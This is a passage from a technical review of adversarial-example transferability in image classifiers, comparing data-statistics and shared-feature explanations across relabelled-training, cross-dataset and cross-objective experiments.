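The best perturbation for the positive class points along $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, and the best one for the negative class points the opposite way. This sum adds up the images of one class and subtracts those of the other, so a perturbation that looks like noise is a weighted difference between the two classes. If a new network trains on the perturbed images with target labels $t_n$, its decisions follow the sign of

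$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\, x_n^\top z}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n \big\rVert}$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights. The first term comes from the original images with their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations, and it always has the same sign as $F(z)$. If the second term is larger, the new network makes the same decision as one trained on correctly labelled images.

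With random labels, most of the contributions to the first term cancel. For a test image that weakly resembles many training images, the first term is at most of order $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, while the second term, which comes from the perturbations, is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$. With a hundred times as many training images, the ratio of the second term to the first is therefore about ten times larger. If a test image instead closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest, both terms are of order $d/N$, and the wrong label of a near-duplicate can determine the prediction. Test sets seldom contain near-duplicates of training images, which fits the high accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues observed.

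The theory explains less of the result on the fixed-permutation dataset, which is the stronger evidence. With only two classes, a fixed permutation reverses every label, so the wrong votes add up instead of cancelling. If all the weights are equal and the images are perpendicular with length $\sqrt{d}$, the second term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/N}$. But the theorem requires the perturbed images to be nearly perpendicular too, which limits $\varepsilon$ to at most about that order of magnitude. To handle reversed labels, Kumano and colleagues also assumed that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is part of what the experiment was meant to establish.

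The theory also covers perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. A network trained only on these noise images can still classify natural images. Because the training images contain no photographs, its success can't come from objects that happen to match the label, such as a horse in the background of a picture labelled "horse".

The second analysis applies to any data distribution but assumes a very wide hidden layer. In Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder. For the simplest loss, it points along

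$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k$$

In ReLU networks, $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a neuron with random starting weights is active on both images, so images that activate the same neurons as $x_n$ contribute more to its perturbation.

The paper then gives three conditions under which a network trained only on perturbations agrees with one trained on ordinary images. Each network's output consists of a main part, calculable from the training data and $\Phi$, and error terms. Each main part must outweigh the error terms, and the two main parts must have the same sign. More dimensions, more training images and larger perturbations all make the size conditions easier to meet. The same-sign condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it would always hold if $\Phi$ were the same for all pairs of images, because both main parts would then be positive multiples of $\sum_k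 y_k x_k^\top z$. $\Phi$ varies between pairs, so the signs can differ.

In both analyses, the attack reveals a statistic of the training data, roughly the difference between the average images of the two classes. This is a precise version of the data-statistics account. But the result applies to networks with a single hidden layer, and it is not known how much carries over to a ResNet-50.

### Perturbations built not to transfer

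The data-statistics account implies that perturbations without predictive statistics should be useless for relabelled training. Nakkiran tested this with the bugs described earlier, which fool one network and leave others unaffected. His attack on a network $f$ lowers the sum of two losses:

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$, and the second pushes ten separately trained networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ towards the correct class $y$. All eleven networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. He then repeated the fixed-permutation experiment with these perturbations and with ordinary PGD, using budgets of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

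| Attack | Targeted transfer to a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network also learned almost nothing about the correct classes from perturbations that did not transfer. It learned from the visible objects instead and gave the shifted labels. Engstrom and colleagues took this as further support for their view. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line between transfer and learning. They also used the dataset to argue against Wallace's explanation. The source network assigns Nakkiran's images their wrong labels, just as it does with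 ordinary adversarial images, yet training on them does not reproduce the source network's decision boundary. Labels that agree with the source network are therefore not enough for distillation.

The link between transfer and learning is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because the second term of Nakkiran's loss both removes features that the ten networks share and rewards changes that make those networks more confident in the original class. The altered images may therefore contain extra evidence for that class, and the fixed-permutation dataset pairs this evidence with the wrong label. That could help explain why accuracy on the correct labels was only 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

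The objection to using these bugs as evidence about transfer also applies to using them as evidence about learning. A perturbation chosen to leave ten networks unaffected will probably not fool a similar new network or teach it the target class, whichever account is right.

Engstrom and colleagues wrote that networks trained on the fixed-permutation dataset generalise better from non-robust features than from robust ones, as their own result of 43.7% against 16.2% shows. Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ result for PGD agrees, but in the $\ell_\infty$ norm his network predicted the shifted label far more often than the correct one. A network can therefore learn from non-robust features when robust ones are present, but which kind it learns more from depends on the attack and the training.

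Nakkiran's other example, the "adversarial squares", shows that bugs can also arise without anyone designing them. Some of the black and white images in this dataset have wrong labels, and to memorise them a network has to give opposite answers to nearly identical images. Its output therefore changes steeply over short distances, which makes the network easy to attack. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples.

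If two such networks had memorised the same images, both would give wrong answers in the same places, and an attack might transfer between them even though it exploits nothing predictive in the wider distribution. Nakkiran reports no transfer rates for the squares, so the example shows only that bugs can occur in ordinary training, but not that they stay specific to one network.

### Sorting perturbations by their effect on other networks

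Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelled experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. With random labels, as noted earlier, accuracy was 62.0% with ordinary perturbations and 11.3% with Nakkiran's method. On the fixed-permutation dataset, the same change in perturbations lowered accuracy from 33.4% to 7.8%. The 11.3% result is the clearest evidence that Nakkiran's perturbations contain almost no usable information, because with random labels any extra evidence for the original class is unrelated to the label and cannot push accuracy below chance.

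Their way of sorting perturbations, described earlier in words, compares the outputs of four other networks before and after the attack. Let $\bar f$ be the average output of these networks. For an original image $x$ with class $y$ and an adversarial version $x'$ with target class $t$, their metric is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\ \bar f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is its average for pairs of ordinary images from classes $y$ and $t$. A value of 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' output as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 means their output hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation a bug.

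The table shows the share of successful perturbations with a value below 0.1. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Budget, $\ell_\infty$ | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% |
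| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – |

As the budget grows, bugs make up a smaller share of successful attacks and perturbations that affect all the networks make up a larger one. The percentages include only successful attacks, and with a budget of 1/255 the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 66.5% of the attacked images correctly, so bugs are a large share of a small number of successes at that budget. Crawford and colleagues conclude that reaching a bug often takes a smaller change than manipulating a predictive feature, but that PGD tends to manipulate predictive features when its budget is large enough.

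Their results also help interpret the original experiment. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation needed an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.38 (standard deviation 0.21) to manipulate the features that the networks shared. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a length of 0.5, which would be enough for many images but probably not for all. The new networks may have learned nothing from some of the relabelled images, so the remaining images could be more informative than an accuracy of 43.7% suggests.

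The metric cannot explain transfer, because it uses transfer to sort the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues assume that networks trained from different starting weights have similar decision boundaries because they use the same predictive features. If the networks instead shared an internal quirk with no predictive value, perturbations that exploited it would also score highly, and the metric would count them as using the data.

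They therefore checked the metric against two properties that do not depend on the ensemble. Perturbations that exploit predictive features should be useful for training on relabelled images, and their effect should survive the random image changes described earlier. Ordinary PGD passed both tests, and Nakkiran's method failed both. The second test used a budget of 16/255.

This comparison does not control for how far each attack pushes an image past the decision boundary. With such a large budget, unrestricted PGD can push an image so far into the target class's region that a small rotation or crop will not bring it back out. Nakkiran's method, as Crawford and colleagues ran it, must also meet constraints on the four other networks, so its images may end up in a narrow region close to the boundary. Images from the two attacks could then differ in stability even if neither contained predictive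 information. A fairer test would compare images that the attacked network assigns to the target class with equal confidence. Both checks also compare only the two extremes, although Crawford and colleagues think perturbations probably lie on a continuum.

### What the results leave open about internals

The strongest evidence from these experiments is the 43.7% accuracy after training on the fixed-permutation dataset. Leaked robust features cannot explain this result, because they point to the wrong class, and a bug with no predictive value would not help on images that the source network had never trained on. Ordinary perturbations must therefore contain information that predicts the target class. But the accuracy doesn't show how much of a perturbation's effect comes from that information, or how the two networks use it internally.

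Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a possible explanation of the same result based on internal features. They suggest that adversarial attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, meaning groups of connected features that the network uses for real images. A new network could then learn something useful from the attacks. They did not run their own relabelled-data experiment.

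The small network P from the discussion of superposition shows how their suggestion could work. Its best perturbation for moving an input from class 2 to class 1 is proportional to $(1, -1, 1.41)$. The first two entries add true evidence for class 1 and remove true evidence for class 2. The third adds evidence for class 3, which raises the class 1 score only through interference, because the two classes' directions overlap. A new network trained on such inputs with the label "class 1" can learn correctly that the first entry supports class 1 and the second counts against it, and wrongly that the third supports class 1. The correct part could be enough for good accuracy on ordinary inputs, even though interference produced half of the attack's change in the gap between the class 1 and class 2 scores.

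Superposition could therefore still play a large role in transfer even when relabelled training succeeds. That success shows that perturbations contain predictive information, but it doesn't establish that this information makes them transfer. In P's case, the interference could also affect a second network with the same arrangement of features, while the true evidence would affect any competent network.

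In Kumano and colleagues' theoretical analysis of wide networks, the source network and the new one start from independent random weights, so no hidden neuron in one corresponds to a particular neuron in the other. The hidden neurons hardly change during training, so neither network learns new hidden features. The two networks' predictions can still agree because their outputs depend on the same weighted sums of training images.

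The two networks are alike in another sense, which a supporter of shared features could cite. In a very wide layer, random differences between neurons average out, so $\Phi$ is nearly the same for both networks, and their hidden layers arrange images in almost the same way. Similarity measures that ignore rotations would therefore show a close match. But this match comes from the architecture and how the starting weights are drawn, so it would exist before training.

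## Transfer between models trained on different data

In the relabelled-data experiments, both networks learned from versions of the same images. Training the source and target models on different data tests more directly how much transfer depends on the data. Researchers have done this in three ways.

| What differs | What stays the same | Data-statistics account predicts | Shared-features account predicts |
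|---|---|---|---|
| The sample | The distribution and the classes | Transfer, because both samples contain the same statistics | Transfer, because the same distribution leads to similar features |
| The classes | The collection the images come from | Transfer only between classes with predictive statistics in common | Transfer wherever both models compute the features that the attack changes |
| The collection | At most the task and the architecture | Less transfer as the statistics diverge | Transfer for as long as the models develop similar internals |

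### Disjoint samples

Szegedy and colleagues tried the first design in 2013, according to *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020). They trained simple fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Attacks still transferred between networks trained on different images, but substantially less often than between networks trained on the same images.

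Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split 50,000 MNIST training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000. They trained one model of each of five kinds on each set and attacked every model with altered versions of 10,000 test images. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, more than 94% of the altered images also fooled models trained on the other sets. For deep networks, the lowest rate between any two models was 49%. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted transfer somewhat better. The gradient attacks used a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a black background visibly grey, so these rates are weak evidence of how well faint perturbations transfer.

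Both experiments count against the idea that perturbations mainly exploit memorised training images. If an attack worked by moving an image towards a digit the source model had memorised, it should have little effect on a model that never saw that digit. But the drop Szegedy and colleagues observed suggests that perturbations depend partly on the training sample, as the accidental weight does in the Gaussian example.

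Training models on disjoint samples from the same distribution cannot separate the two accounts, however, because both predict transfer. In an example from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s learn similar weights and so have similar adversarial examples. The only internal variable in such a model is a weighted sum of the pixels, which is also a predictive statistic of the data. Saying that the two models compute the same feature is therefore equivalent to saying that they use the same statistic.

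### Partly overlapping data

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how many classes the source and target networks had in common, and how many training images they shared within those classes. In each test, the two networks had the same architecture and equally large training sets. The researchers measured an attack's success by how far it lowered the target's accuracy on the common classes, averaged over five runs. The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap.

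| Collection | Correlation with class overlap | Correlation with image overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Attacks tended to work better when the networks shared fewer training images on CIFAR-10, or fewer classes on CIFAR-100. Neither account predicts this, and Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain it. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more between runs when the networks shared few classes.

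A change to the attack removed much of the irregularity. Ordinary PGD may make an easy change, such as turning one breed of dog into another, which helps little if the target model was not trained on the second breed. The modified attack masks a random selection of the source model's classes, computes a perturbation, and averages over 100 such selections at each step. With this attack, the number of common classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, and success rose with the number of common images. So part of the irregularity came from the source model's list of classes, which has little to do with either explanation of transfer.

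Sharing training images still had some effect, which again suggests that perturbations depend partly on the training sample. The perturbation budget was also 0.3 here, so the pattern may not hold for smaller perturbations.

### Different classes from one collection

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, removed all overlap in classes. They formed 30 broad classes from ImageNet, each combining five original classes, and trained the source networks on 15 and the target networks on the other 15. In the harder of their two splits, all the dogs went to the source networks and all the cats to the target networks.

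The source networks had never learned the target networks' classes, so a targeted attack could not aim for those classes directly. To find source classes that could stand in for them, the researchers showed the target networks ordinary photographs of the source classes and recorded the predictions. The target networks often classified trains as large vehicles, for example, so an attacker who wants them to classify an image as "large vehicle" can use the source networks to push the image towards "train".

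They compared two attacks, both with a budget of 16/255. One raised the source networks' output for the stand-in class. The other worked on intermediate layers, where small auxiliary classifiers had learned to recognise each class from the activations. It changed the image until those activations resembled the stand-in class and differed from the original ones. The table shows how often the target networks gave the intended answer, averaged over six architectures.

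| Stand-in class (source) | Intended class (target) | Output attack | Intermediate-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Large vehicle | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Insect | Spider | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Spaniel | House cat | 5.1% | 22.5% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Fruit | Fungus | 2.2% | 5.6% |

These rates are high for networks with no class in common. The intermediate-layer attack from trains made the target networks misclassify 60.8% of the images. If those errors had been spread evenly across the 14 wrong classes, only 4.3% of the images would have been classified as large vehicles.

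The results do not show that the same features changed in the source and target networks, because the researchers did not examine the target networks' activations. Changing the source's intermediate activations worked much better than changing its output, and this gap may reflect shared internal features. But the output attack also had a handicap unrelated to the target's internals. It aims to cross boundaries between the source's own 15 classes, which a network with other classes does not have. The researchers had also chosen the layers for the other attack by testing which ones gave good transfer between their source networks.

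Comparing trains with boats is more informative, because the source networks, target networks and intended class were the same for both. The overall similarity of the networks therefore cannot explain why one stand-in worked seven times as often as the other, so the explanation must be specific to the classes. Perhaps trains and large vehicles share rows of windows and long metal sides. Supporters of the data-statistics account would say that these patterns predict both classes, while supporters of shared features would say that both networks have learned to detect them.

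The boat results are difficult to reconcile with a simple version of either explanation. The target networks also tended to classify ordinary photographs of boats as large vehicles, so those photographs must contain something the networks associate with large vehicles, but pushing an image towards "boat" rarely added it. The resemblance may lie in large shapes, which a faint perturbation cannot create, while the source networks' fragile cues for boats may include things like the texture of water.

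Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the successful transfers to features common to the two data distributions, which this report calls predictive statistics. Three target architectures also confused much the same classes on ordinary images, so which classes resemble each other seems to depend more on the data than on the architecture. Similar statistics in related classes are enough to explain the results, but networks trained on such classes may well develop similar internal features too, and the experiment does not rule that out.

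### Different collections

The same researchers also used source networks trained on ImageNet to attack networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. When they pushed images towards "shoe shop", a class in both datasets, the intermediate-layer attack succeeded 80.8% of the time. Pushing images towards "mountain tent" produced the answer "campsite" 59.5% of the time, but pushing them towards "geyser" produced "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time. With 365 classes, even 6.6% is well above chance. Attacks can therefore transfer between models trained on different datasets, at least when both datasets contain photographs of similar things.

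Recordings from body sensors can differ more. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) trained networks with the same architecture to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from accelerometer readings. The UCI dataset came from 30 people with a smartphone at the waist, MHEALTH from ten people with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle, and Daily Log from seven people going about their day.

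Untargeted attacks transferred well between networks trained on different people from the same dataset, though less well for the Daily Log dataset. Transfer was weaker across datasets. Attacks computed on the UCI network changed the MHEALTH network's prediction in at most 40.2% of cases, and never to the activity the attacker had chosen. With the smallest perturbation budget, 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the untargeted rate was below 0.2%.

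Untargeted attacks transferred from Daily Log to UCI at a rate of up to 82.5%, but only with a perturbation budget of 0.9, nearly half the full range of the signal. The highest targeted rate was 11.7%, which may not reflect transfer. A one-step attack with the smallest budget produced the chosen activity in 11.5% of cases on the UCI network but in only 0.4% on the Daily Log network used to compute it. The UCI network may have tended to output that activity when the signal was disturbed.

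Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain the decline with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that datasets from different distributions share fewer non-robust features. As support, they report that targeted attacks transferred better when the target network was more accurate on the source network's test data. But this accuracy measures how similarly the two networks respond to ordinary inputs, so either shared internal features or shared dataset statistics could explain the result.

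Their results for different sensor positions also complicate the pattern. Targeted attacks computed on a wrist network succeeded up to 80% of the time on a chest network, while those computed on an ankle network always failed on a wrist network. Yet in both pairs, each network classified less than a quarter of the other's data correctly. The wrist and chest networks may have had something in common, but it could not be detected from their accuracy on each other's ordinary data.

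### Matched pairs of deepfake detectors

Two datasets usually differ in many ways at once, and networks trained on them often differ too. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated some of these differences. They trained 60 networks to tell real faces from deepfakes, which are faces that AI has altered or generated. The 60 detectors covered every combination of three factors:

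- **Backbone:** one of six network designs, three convolutional and three transformers.
- **Pretraining:** earlier training on either ImageNet or face recognition.
- **Training data:** fakes made by swapping faces, transferring expressions, generating whole faces or editing faces, or a mixture of all four.

For each detector, the researchers altered 2,000 fake images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to make the detector label them as real. They then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors. They used two methods: AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT, which optimises each perturbation to remain effective under small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and added noise. Both methods almost always fooled the source detector, but the average transfer rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

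Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of a factor by comparing pairs of detectors that matched in that factor with pairs that did not, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the increase in the transfer rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What source and target have in common | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
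| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family only | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

The training data mattered about six times as much for CW-EOT as for AutoAttack, and the backbone mattered less. This may be because a perturbation has to exploit a fairly stable pattern to survive rotations and noise, and stable patterns are more likely to come from the data than from the fine geometry of one network. Similarly, Crawford and colleagues found that random image changes undid most of Nakkiran's bugs but few ordinary perturbations. If this explanation is right, the reason perturbations transfer depends partly on the attack.

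Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone may have similar sensitivities to their input, while those trained on the same data may learn overlapping representations or non-robust cues. They did not measure gradients or representations, so the training data could still affect transfer through internal features. They also trained each of the 60 detectors only once, so they could not estimate how much transfer varies between training runs.

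Many detectors also share weaknesses that the low averages don't reveal. For each image, the researchers picked the most effective perturbation from sources that had a different backbone from the target and whose training sets lacked at least some of the target's fakes. This raised the average success rate to 64.5%. The figure is an upper bound, because it allows 60 to 80 attempts per image and requires knowing which attempt works. The eligible sources could also have the same pretraining as the target.

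### What pretraining passes on

Pretraining complicates any test with different data, because two models that start from the same pretrained network share both earlier data and internal features. The design of the deepfake study allows a partial separation of the two, because detectors can inherit the same weights only if they have the same backbone. The pretraining effect is an average over 870 matched comparisons, and the source and target had different backbones in 750 of them (30 ordered pairs of backbones times 25 pairs of training sets).

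Inherited weights therefore cannot explain the whole effect for CW-EOT. Even if they had raised transfer by the full 100 points in the other 120 comparisons, the average increase between different backbones would still have been at least 8.6 points. Separate networks evidently acquired shared weaknesses from the same pretraining. But the two kinds of pretraining used different objectives as well as different images, so the images may not be the only cause.

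The backbone effect doesn't separate similar architecture from inherited features, because in 40 of its 90 comparisons the source and target also had the same pretraining and presumably started from the same weights. Belonging to the same broad family, such as transformers, increased transfer much less than sharing a backbone did.

Inherited features can be enough for transfer by themselves. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, fine-tuned 352 networks from publicly available pretrained ones, using four methods and four datasets. One of their attacks uses only the pretrained network $B$. It searches within the budget for an altered image $x'$ that maximises

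$$1 - \cos\big(B(x'),\, B(x)\big)$$

so that the internal representation of $x'$ points in as different a direction as possible from that of the original $x$. The attack uses no labels, no fine-tuning data and no part of the final classifier. It still outperformed a strong attack that repeatedly queries the target, and came close to attacks with full access to it.

The shared-features account predicts this for models with similar internals but different training data. However, the fine-tuned networks had similar internals because they began as copies of one network, so the result does not show that separately trained networks develop features similar enough for the same attack to work.

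Bortsova and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from random weights, using eye photographs, chest X-rays and images of lymph node tissue. Pretraining could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures, which cannot start from the same weights. Training the source and target on different data reduced transfer considerably, and the reduction was larger when their architectures also differed.

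### Accuracy and common image statistics

In the medical study, pretraining increased transfer most where it also improved accuracy most. More accurate networks may be closer to the same best classifier, as in the Gaussian example, so the increase need not come from anything specific to ImageNet. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on commercial vision systems, also cannot separate the effects of pretraining and accuracy, because its pretrained source models were about 5% more accurate than the others. For object classification, the pretrained models were worse at untargeted transfer but better at targeted transfer, so neither higher accuracy nor pretraining improves every kind of attack.

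The target's accuracy also affects measured transfer, because a model that already misclassifies many images will appear easy to fool. Mamede and colleagues avoided this by counting only fakes that the target had first classified correctly, and Inkawhich and colleagues did the same with their starting images. This excludes existing mistakes, but a weaker model may still have lower confidence in its correct answers and change them after a smaller disturbance. Targeted success rates are less affected by this problem, but a detector with only two possible answers has no separate targeted test.

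Different photographs also share low-level patterns. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that lizards and snakes have similar scaly textures, so two networks can exploit the same statistic even if they share no classes or training images. Collections of photographs are therefore unlikely to provide the decisive case, in which two networks have similar internal features but exploit no shared statistic. Accelerometer readings may come closer. Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that targeted transfer from UCI to MHEALTH fell to zero, but they did not compare the two networks' internal features, which may have differed as much as the data.

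## Whether the training data fix which features a model learns

Comparing models trained on different data shows how much transfer depends on the data. The reverse experiment keeps the data the same and changes the model's architecture, objective or training method. If the data's statistics alone explained transfer, attacks should still transfer between any two accurate, vulnerable models trained on that data.

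### One dataset, two weaknesses

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found a case where attacks do not transfer. They used a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear model adds up weighted pixel values, while the quadratic model adds up weighted products of pairs of pixel values. Both were more than 98% accurate on ordinary MNIST images, and single-step gradient attacks with an $\ell_2$ length of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

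The researchers then added an artificial cue to two pixels at the centre of each image. The pixels' values, $p$ and $q$, have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Their product $pq$ is negative for 3s and positive for 7s, so it predicts the label perfectly. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which only the combination of two inputs matters.

Only the quadratic model can use the product. If each pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes, any weighted sum $ap + bq$ averages zero for both 3s and 7s, so the linear model still uses the strokes of the digit. An attack on the linear model changes the strokes, and an attack on the quadratic model changes the centre pixels so that their product switches sign. Neither attack fooled the other model, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations.

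As with the imagined pair of networks that classified by colour and by shape, the training data contained both statistics, but each model used only one. Both accounts of transfer predict the failure, because the two models use different statistics and compute different things.

The same paper shows that ordinary data can strongly constrain different learners. The researchers computed the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each test image by a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Computing this perturbation required no model. It left a faint trace of another digit in some images, but a person could still read them easily.

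| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

With two equally common classes, a change that only hid the digit would leave accuracy near 50%. Accuracy was 39% and 43%, so the shift pushed images towards the other class. This is good evidence for the data-statistics account, because nobody used a network's internal features to make the perturbation.

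How well the shift works still depends on the model. Tramèr and colleagues proved that it fools an accurate classifier if it moves the classifier's internal representation in roughly the direction between the two classes' average representations. The convolutional network didn't meet this condition, and it resisted the shift best. The task is also unusually simple, because a weighted sum of pixels is almost enough to solve it. Most learners will therefore end up using much the same statistic, though they have more room to differ on photographs.

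### Training with and without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared four ways of training on photographs:

- **Supervised learning** trains a network to predict labels.
- **Contrastive learning** trains it to give similar representations to two randomly altered versions of the same image, and different ones to different images.
- **Masked image modelling** hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
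- **Diffusion training** adds random noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

Only supervised learning uses labels. To find out whether the other methods can use non-robust features, Li and colleagues built new training images with a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. For each photograph $x$, the procedure takes an unrelated starting image and adjusts it to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

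where $g$ gives the activations in a network's second-to-last layer. The new image $x_r$ takes the label of $x$. Because the starting image has nothing to do with that label, only the patterns that the network responds to can connect the new image with its label. With an ordinary network and a small budget, the result still looks like the starting image, and the set of all such images is a non-robust dataset. With an adversarially trained network and no budget, the result visibly resembles the labelled class, and the set is a robust dataset.

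Li and colleagues trained a network on each dataset by each method. They trained a linear classifier on the network's activations and tested it on ordinary images. To get a feature's relative usefulness, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary training images. Their summary score is the lowest of the four results. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The original experiments of Ilyas and colleagues used only supervised learning, and there the two values were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823.

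The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 under supervised learning, 0.141 under diffusion training and 0.074 under contrastive learning. The paper also gives the lowest of its four values as 0.134, which conflicts with the 0.074, so it must contain a misprint, but the drop is large either way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

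However, the low scores may mean only that the label-free methods had something easier to learn. Training without labels doesn't push a network to learn statistics that matter only for predicting labels. The non-robust dataset makes this problem worse because each image clearly shows its starting photograph, and a label-free method can do its whole task with that visible content. The visible content is unrelated to the assigned label, so features based on it give the linear classifier added afterwards little help in predicting that label. Supervised training does push a network to use the faint pattern, because nothing else in the images predicts their labels.

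Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which partly tests the objection. They extracted non-robust features from the label-free networks, this time starting from random noise instead of photographs, and trained new networks on them. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where chance accuracy is 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised training | Same method as the source |
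|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 18.7% | 60.0% |
| Masked image modelling | 12.0% | 22.2% |
| Diffusion training | 14.1% | 31.1% |

Supervised training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, and the 60.0% score shows that the images made with the contrastive network contain such patterns. Yet the supervised network reached only 18.7%, or 22.2% when the images started from photographs. It presumably fitted its training labels with other patterns that don't carry over to ordinary images. The objection can't explain this result, so the training method does affect which predictive statistics a network learns. The other two rows are less informative because even the matching method learned little from those images.

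The researchers then tested transfer between networks that had all been trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They added a linear classifier to each network trained without labels and attacked the two together, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks with three different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. In this test, the training objective mattered more than the architecture. Hwang and colleagues had found that architecture, in turn, mattered more than the starting weights, learning rate or weight decay.

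Part of the failure comes from the attacks. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 59.8% when they left out the random image changes and the extra layers that only contrastive training uses. A simpler attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original position, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Networks trained by different methods may therefore share more weaknesses than the first attacks revealed.

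### Ordinary training on robust features

The robust dataset provides another test of how far the data determine what a network learns. A network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on it in the ordinary way was accurate on normal photographs and resisted attacks fairly well. A network trained on the non-robust dataset was accurate but had almost no resistance. The researchers concluded that vulnerability does not stem from a specific type of model or training method, because changing only the data had produced a robust network.

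Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under targeted PGD with several budgets.

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

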